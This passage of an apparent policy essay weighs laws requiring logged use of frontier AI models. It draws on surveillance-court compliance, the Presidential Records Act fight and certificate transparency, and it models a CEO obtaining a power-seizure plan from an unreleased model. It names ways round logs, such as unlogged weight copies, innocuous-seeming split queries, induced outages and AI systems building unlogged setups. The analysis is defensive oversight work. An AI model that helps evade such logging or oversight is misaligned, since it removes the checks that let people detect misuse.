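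Officials had until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. By late October they had done neither, and EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to obtain the ruling. A government fact sheet dated eight days after the ruling reported 98.9% compliance by the FBI and did not mention the court's findings. The public debate over renewal has therefore lacked what may be the best available assessment of how complete the logs are.

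### The Presidential Records Act

The president and his staff also have to keep records. For about 200 years, presidents owned their papers. After Richard Nixon resigned, he made an agreement that would have allowed his White House tapes to be destroyed eventually. Congress took control of the tapes, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in 1977. Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains how the Presidential Records Act of 1978 then made later presidents' official records public property. A president must document his official activities and controls the records until he leaves office, when the National Archives takes over.

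The act does not require anyone to block messages sent outside official accounts. If a White House aide sends an official message from a personal phone, the message still goes through, and the law then requires a copy in an official account within 20 days. The banks whose staff used WhatsApp had the same problem.

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch by custom, concluded that the act is unconstitutional and that the president need not comply. It argued mainly that none of the powers the Constitution gives Congress covers the president's papers. Congress's power to regulate government agencies, it said, doesn't extend to the office of the president. It also took Congress's inaction before the 1970s as a sign that no such power exists. It said the 1977 decision was wrong and, in any case, applied only to one exceptional set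 of records. The administration has also argued in court that keeping so many records is a burden and could discourage frank advice, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service sets out several replies to the Justice Department's opinion. In 1977 the Supreme Court expressly accepted that Congress could act to preserve presidential records, although it didn't identify which clause of the Constitution gave Congress that power. The Constitution also lets Congress regulate property belonging to the United States, an argument the opinion doesn't address. The property argument is somewhat circular, because the two sides disagree about who owns the papers. But the act took ownership only of future presidents' records, so every president it covers took office knowing the rule. The Justice Department also portrayed the act as a way for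 Congress to obtain presidential papers, but the act gives Congress no right to a sitting president's records.

The records also have practical uses. John Bellinger, a former White House lawyer, told KJZZ that a written document is often the only record of what a president and a foreign leader said to each other. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who considers the act too broad, thinks Congress could probably pass a more "thoughtful" preservation law.

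On 20 May Judge John Bates ordered several White House offices and the chief of staff to comply with the Presidential Records Act while the case continues. Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that new White House guidance had allowed for some official use of personal devices but did not provide for preserving the messages. Bates found that Congress can regulate government property and that the act serves a legitimate purpose. His order does not cover President Trump or Vice President Vance personally, so although the president's staff must preserve his records, the order would not directly stop him from destroying his own notes.

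The administration appealed, and in September the Justice Department asked the appeals court to cancel the order (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Says Records Act Chills 'Candid' White House Advice*). Lawmakers, national security veterans and former archivists had filed briefs supporting the order, according to *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026), a statement from American Oversight, one of the groups behind the lawsuit. At the hearing on 16 October, the judges pressed the government's lawyer on the limits of a president's authority over his work documents (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, and tough questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the decision.

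### When the enforcer answers to the person being logged

The FBI's controls work best on ordinary agents, who can't remove the software's prompts. They are weaker against senior officials. The FBI's leaders can downgrade its auditing office, and the Justice Department can declare a records law void for the president who chose the attorney general. The National Security Division is independent of the FBI, but both are part of the Justice Department and answer to the attorney general.

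Congress barred political appointees from approving searches about politicians and journalists, to shield these decisions from political influence. According to the FBI, its director is its only political appointee. Dan Bongino had not been a career FBI employee before he became deputy director in March 2025, but the department appointed him to a career position, so he could approve these searches. The Inspector General found no breach of the ban. But an official can legally count as independent and still owe his job to the administration.

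The surveillance court is much more independent, and its rulings in 2018 and 2021 led to several of the FBI's reforms. But it learns of violations mainly from the government's own reports, so it heard about the filter only after the Justice Department's lawyers noticed it. It also has to consider what would happen if it withheld approval from the whole programme. In March 2026 it reportedly found serious problems and still authorised another year of collection. The FDA made a similar choice when it exempted essential medicines from its ban on the Divi's factory.

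Giving an outside body more power over the president would raise a constitutional problem. The Supreme Court accepted the law on Nixon's records partly because control of them stayed within the executive branch, but this also meant that the people who enforced the law worked for that branch. A statute that let an independent body block a president's use of an AI model would probably face a stronger challenge than the Presidential Records Act does now. Legislators may prefer to exempt such uses, as the EU did for national security. Even without an exemption, officials can shrink a record-keeping mandate over time, as the SEC did with its trading audit trail.

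Browser makers don't depend on the state in this way. Chrome's rule applied even to some of the US government's intranet sites, and the check runs on citizens' own devices, where officials cannot simply switch it off. But this independence has no special legal protection. A legislature could order browser makers to accept certain certificates, and a company might give in to avoid losing government contracts.

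Google's own power over websites is largely unaccountable. It is an unelected company that decides which logs count and how many receipts a certificate needs. After the Sabre log's error, the owners of the affected sites had no right to a hearing before browsers rejected their certificates. Visitors can switch browsers, but this does little to limit Google's power if the other browser enforces the same rule.

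This power is tolerable mainly because the check is narrow. Chrome checks for valid receipts under published rules, regardless of who runs a site or what it publishes. An AI company that could refuse an elected government's requests at its own discretion would have much more power, and AI companies' leaders are among the people Forethought worries about. It is therefore safer if a party outside the state can refuse only when a record is missing, whatever the user wants to do.

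## What a refusal rule for frontier AI would have to contain

A legislature that wanted unlogged use of a frontier model to fail, not just be punishable, would have to decide who must refuse it and what proof they need to see. It could write such a law in at least four ways, none of which appears in the AI laws of the EU, California or New York.

| Legal form | What the law would require | Who refuses | What proof they see | Main way round |
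|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving rule | Release no output until a log has acknowledged the request | The developer's software | A receipt from the log | Running a copy of the model without that software |
| Acceptance ban | Accept no AI work without a log receipt | Regulators, banks, hospitals and other regulated recipients | Receipts attached to the work | Passing off AI work as human work |
| Operating licence | Stop running frontier models when logging fails | The developer's suppliers, such as cloud providers | Regular checkpoints from the log | Sending checkpoints on time while some requests go unlogged |
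| Personal liability | Neither run nor permit unlogged use | Engineers and managers, whom the law protects if they refuse | The receipts and software settings they can see | Giving the job to loyal staff or to AI systems |

### Holding back the answer until the log responds

Serving software passes users' requests to a model and returns its answers. Under a serving rule, it would also send each request to a log. The model could start work immediately, but the software would hold back the answer until the log returned a signed receipt.

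The law would have to specify when the log may sign for an entry. Computers often report that they have saved something while it is still in temporary memory. If the log signs at that point and then crashes, the entry is lost even though the user has the answer. Waiting until the entry is in permanent storage prevents this but takes longer.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured the difference with a prototype on one Apple M4 Pro computer. In the main test, four parallel workers sent prompts of 2,048 bytes, about a page of text. When the prototype signed receipts for entries still in memory, it handled about 27,000 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for permanent storage, it handled about 240 a second with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. Each receipt records which method the prototype used, so a law could require the slower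 one.

A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters when a model takes several seconds to answer, but the lower rate could matter more. At 240 requests a second, one machine can record about 21 million a day. If 5,000 employees each made 200 requests a day, the machine would need about 70 minutes to record them all. A public service with a billion requests a day would need about 48 such machines, even if the requests arrived at a steady rate.

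Adding workers did not help, because the prototype queues entries and writes them one at a time. With eight workers, the rate stayed about the same and the median delay doubled to 32 milliseconds. The queue guards against lost records. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a log that several programs could write to at once silently lost about 10% of the records with two writers and 31% with eight. A company that needs more capacity should therefore run several logs, each with its own queue.

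Beshane's test used a simple text filter in place of an AI model and left out network travel time, which a log run by an outside organisation would add to every request. The prototype stored fingerprints of the prompts rather than their full text, which would take longer to save. An earlier version of the project came with performance claims that its published software could not reproduce, so the new figures need independent confirmation. But most staff could tolerate a delay even ten times as long as the one measured.

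Bypassing the software is a more serious problem than delay. Beshane's prototype does not protect against an administrator who replaces the software, keys and logs together, or against a request that never passes through it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe the same weakness in their own logging system. They suggest running the software on hardware that can sign a statement of which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the company had not altered the approved version. They have not built this, and an attacker who stole the hardware's signing key could still fake the statement.

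The signed statement also covers only the servers that an outsider knows about. An insider with a copy of the model's weights could run the model elsewhere. A stricter law could require companies to keep the weights encrypted and have an outside party release the key only to servers running the approved software. But staff who train a model probably need access to the unencrypted weights at some point. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. A chief executive may be better able than a spy to get around a company's defenses, because she can give the security team orders.

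The law would also need to define "request" broadly, or some uses would go unlogged, as uses of the FBI's filter did. The definition should cover batch jobs and calls from one AI agent to another, and each log entry should name the person who started the work.

### Refusal by recipients, suppliers and engineers

An acceptance ban resembles clearance invoicing, in which every VAT invoice needs an approval code. But a document without an AI receipt may have a human author, and the recipient often can't tell. The law could require senders to attach a receipt or declare that they had not used a frontier model. A false declaration would still pass the check, and only the threat of a later penalty could deter it.

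A sender could also attach a genuine receipt from an unrelated request. To prevent this, the log entry could include a fingerprint of the model's answer, which the recipient would compare with the submitted text. If the sender had edited the answer, the recipient would need the original as well.

An operating licence could lapse without an official's decision. For example, an outside log could send the regulator a checkpoint every hour, and the licence could end if none arrived for a day. The FDA took 104 days to ban the Divi's factory. But the company's servers would still work after its licence lapsed. The law would have to order cloud providers to cut the company off, and a company with its own data centres might have no supplier that could easily cut it off.

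The checkpoints also show only that the log is running. They would still arrive on time if the log missed one request in 10,000. And a lapse would cut off every customer because of the developer's failure, so the regulator would face pressure to grant extensions, as the FDA did with drug tracing. A lapse that at first suspended only the staff's access would be easier to enforce.

Licensing what a company does internally has precedents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed the rules in areas such as dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, and found that they often limit internal access and use. It recommends that AI companies set tiers of access according to need and create a board to oversee internal deployment. A licence could make these recommendations legal conditions.

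Personal liability gives the responsibility for refusing to an engineer, who has much less to gain from the misuse than the executive does. Protecting the engineer matters at least as much as the penalty, because she may lose her job for refusing an order. Unlike California's SB 53, a logging law could protect anyone who refuses to switch off a required log, whatever the reason for the order, so the engineer would not have to guess what the executive was planning.

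Liability should cover only people who knowingly run or permit unlogged use. Otherwise, an honest mistake in a settings file could become an offence, and staff might hide faults they should report.

### An AI-written drug application

Suppose a drug company makes 600 requests to a developer's model over a month to write the clinical sections of an application to the FDA. The model might misstate a result, so the FDA has good reason to want to trace the text back to the requests that produced it.

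By Beshane's figures, the 600 receipts would add about ten seconds of waiting in total under a serving rule. The drug company doesn't control the developer's software, so it can't turn the logging off. It could still run a freely downloadable model on its own servers, without the developer's software.

An acceptance ban would suit this case well. The company needs the FDA's approval, and the FDA could have software check the receipts before anyone reviewed the application. Suppose 50 of the 600 requests were for the model to reanalyse a failed trial until the result looked favourable, and the company submits only the other 550 receipts. Those are all valid, so the application passes the check. But if the FDA can also ask the developer how many requests came from the company's account, it will learn that 50 are missing. The developer's count won't include those 50 if an employee made them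 from a personal account.

An operating licence would barely affect the drug company unless the developer's logging failed. The company would then, through no fault of its own, lose access to the model partway through its work. The law should still accept receipts issued before the lapse, because otherwise a logging failure at an AI company could delay a medicine.

Personal liability would probably deter the medical writer from using her own account, since she gains little from it. It would also apply to a manager who told her to, but a manager whose bonus depends on the drug's approval has more reason to take the risk.

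### A secret request for a plan to seize power

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company asks an unreleased model how a small group could take control of the government. She can get what she needs by reading the answer, without anyone's approval.

A serving rule would log her request before she saw the plan, but she would still get the plan. Because the rule doesn't block dangerous requests that are logged, someone outside her control has to read the entry and act on it. She could make the plan harder to recognize by asking separate questions about lobbying, emergency powers and military command, each of which might look innocent. To avoid leaving an entry at all, she would need a copy of the model that runs without the logging software.

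The acceptance ban would not affect her request, because there is no recipient to refuse it. It could affect a later step if her plan involved selling the army software that the model had written, because the army could demand receipts for the code and examine the requests behind it. A speech or a list of useful allies would not show where it came from.

The operating licence would not help much either. One unlogged conversation doesn't interrupt the checkpoints, so the licence would stay in force. Even if it lapsed, she could keep using the model in the company's own data centre.

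Personal liability could stop her if she needs help. Suppose she needs three engineers to set up an unlogged copy, and each has a 30% chance of refusing and reporting her. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If legal protection raises each engineer's chance to 50%, the combined chance rises to about 88%. These figures are optimistic, because she would ask the people least likely to refuse. And if AI systems can set up the copy for her, as Forethought fears, she may not need to ask anyone.

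### Limits on logging everyone

A law that required companies to log every user would prevent an insider from avoiding the log by posing as a customer, but in the EU it would probably conflict with a series of court rulings on telephone and internet records. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to keep data on all their users' communications. In 2016 it ruled that national laws could not impose such a duty either.

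In October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected several governments' argument that national security was outside EU law, according to its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020). It ruled that countries may not make telecoms providers keep everyone's traffic and location data as a preventive measure, even for national security. Traffic data show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The court applied similar reasoning to personal data held by hosting companies and providers of access to online services. In 2022, it confirmed the general ban in a ruling on Germany's retention law, according to SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general and indiscriminate retention* (2022).

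These cases were not about AI, and it isn't clear which of the rules would apply to a chatbot. But the court mainly objected that the laws covered people whose conduct had no link to the danger. That objection seems even stronger against a log of everyone's AI requests, which can reveal their health, politics and private worries.

The court allowed several exceptions. A country facing a serious, genuine threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. Countries may also require providers to keep data on users' civil identity. The most useful exception for a logging law allows required retention for categories of people chosen by objective and non-discriminatory factors. Staff with access to unreleased frontier models are a small category with a direct link to the danger, so a law limited to privileged access should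 have a much better chance in court than one that covers all customers.

American law gives legislatures more freedom to make companies keep records, but it restricts how officials can obtain them. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to record their customers' identities and copy many of their cheques. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld these duties. It ruled that keeping the records was not a search under the Fourth Amendment because the government could get them only through existing legal process, such as a summons. It also rejected the banks' argument that the duty was too burdensome, finding the costs reasonable and noting that banks took part in the transactions. An AI company likewise takes part in an exchange when it answers a request.

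In the bankers' case, the court also held that a bank, as a corporation, has no privilege against self-incrimination, and that a customer cannot use the privilege to suppress evidence from the bank. An AI company therefore probably could not refuse to keep a log on the ground that the entries might incriminate it or its chief executive.

Inspections are more difficult. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The ruling did not affect the duty to keep the register. Police could still use a subpoena, which is easy to issue, or get a warrant for a surprise inspection.

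The city argued that owners would use the delay to falsify their registers, and the court answered that officers could guard a register until the hearing. Guarding a digital log would be harder because an administrator can delete entries remotely, but a checkpoint held by an outsider would reveal the deletion. The court relaxes its rule for closely regulated industries, but it had by then recognised only four, including liquor sales, so a new industry like frontier AI is unlikely to qualify soon.

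Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that a register deters crime only if hotels fill it in, and that random checks make sure they do. This is a fair objection to a record-keeping duty without checks. A serving rule partly answers it, because the software would check for an entry each time, without a visit from an officer.

Officials may also need a warrant to read what people ask an AI model. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in their banks' records, according to a summary in Tax Notes. The court narrowed that approach in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) explains that police had obtained two hours of a suspect's location history from Google, and that the court ruled this was a search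 even though he had shared the data with the company. The court also described emails and documents stored online as private, in a passage that was not necessary to the decision. AI requests seem close to those examples, but neither ruling decides the point.

A log run by an independent body, with officials obtaining entries through a subpoena or warrant, would therefore be safer than one that sends every entry straight to the government. A challenge could also rest on free speech. In the bankers' case, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the records could expose its members and donors. The court called the claim premature because the government had not asked for their names. A log of political questions put to an AI model could revive the argument.

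### Content, metadata or hashes

A log could store the full text of each request and answer, only the metadata, or a hash of the text. Metadata would show that an executive used an unreleased model for two hours on Sunday night, but not whether she was planning a coup or reviewing a budget.

A hash reveals less than the text but can confirm it later. If the executive hands over a harmless question and claims she asked it, an auditor can hash it and see that it doesn't match the entry. But if she deletes the only copy of the real question, the auditor cannot recover it from the hash. Hashes of short texts can leak information, because anyone can hash a list of likely questions and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each text before hashing prevents this.

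Reviewers learn most from logs that record full content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an AI agent's inputs and outputs, the tools it used, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out of their system because it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns and its form varies between models. In the executive's case, the request and the answer would probably be enough.

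Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a compromise in which the log holds hashes and some metadata, while the full content is stored separately in encrypted form. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 can receive the keys to those three and read no others. In tests on mostly artificial data, recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, not counting the stored content.

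Their design relies on the operator to hand over the keys. An executive who controls the operator could withhold or destroy them, and the log would again contain only hashes. A logging law should therefore require someone outside the company to hold the keys and a copy of the encrypted content. It could split the master key between a court and an independent auditor, so neither alone could read employees' requests. But then nobody could routinely scan the text for signs of a coup. Reviewers would have to begin with the metadata and ask for keys when a pattern looked suspicious, so they might miss a short, ordinary-looking session.

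Even when a record is encrypted, its length can reveal something about its contents. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, points out that a long record may indicate a medical image or a detailed clinical note, and proposes making all entries the same size. This would help the drug company in the earlier example, which wouldn't want a shared log to reveal details of its trial. Kao's employer has filed patent applications on parts of the technology, and his tests used artificial data.

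Storing the full content of ordinary customers' use seems to sacrifice too much privacy for the little evidence it would add about insiders. The case for storing content is stronger for privileged access, because few people have such access and one of them could do great harm.

### Outages and emergencies

If the log stops working, the software must either refuse all requests or let some through unlogged. Beshane's prototype accepts no new requests after it fails to save one. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the agent continues when the outside service that stores its checkpoints is unavailable, which lengthens the period during which tampering could go undetected.

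The choice arises less often if there are spare logs. Suppose a law requires receipts from two particular logs, each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, the software would have to stop about 2% of the time, or about a week a year. If the law instead accepts receipts from any two of five such logs, the software would have to stop for less than two seconds a year on average. Real failures are often related, because logs may share a network or receive the same faulty update, so the actual downtime would be longer.

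Some outages will still happen, and attackers could cause one to shut down a model that hospitals depend on. A law could let released models keep serving customers during an outage if the software saved the entries locally and sent them to the log afterwards, as Brazil allows for invoices. It should be stricter with unreleased models, because a researcher can usually wait an hour and an executive could create an outage by having someone unplug the connection to the log.

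Engineers may occasionally need an unreleased model urgently, for example to respond to a cyberattack, so the law could allow a temporary emergency route. Using it should require approval from two people, at least one of them outside the company, because an exception that the chief executive could approve alone would give her the unlogged access that the law was supposed to prevent. The route should close automatically after a few hours, and its software should still keep a local record. If the outside approver is unreachable, the request should wait, even though this might slow the response to a real attack.
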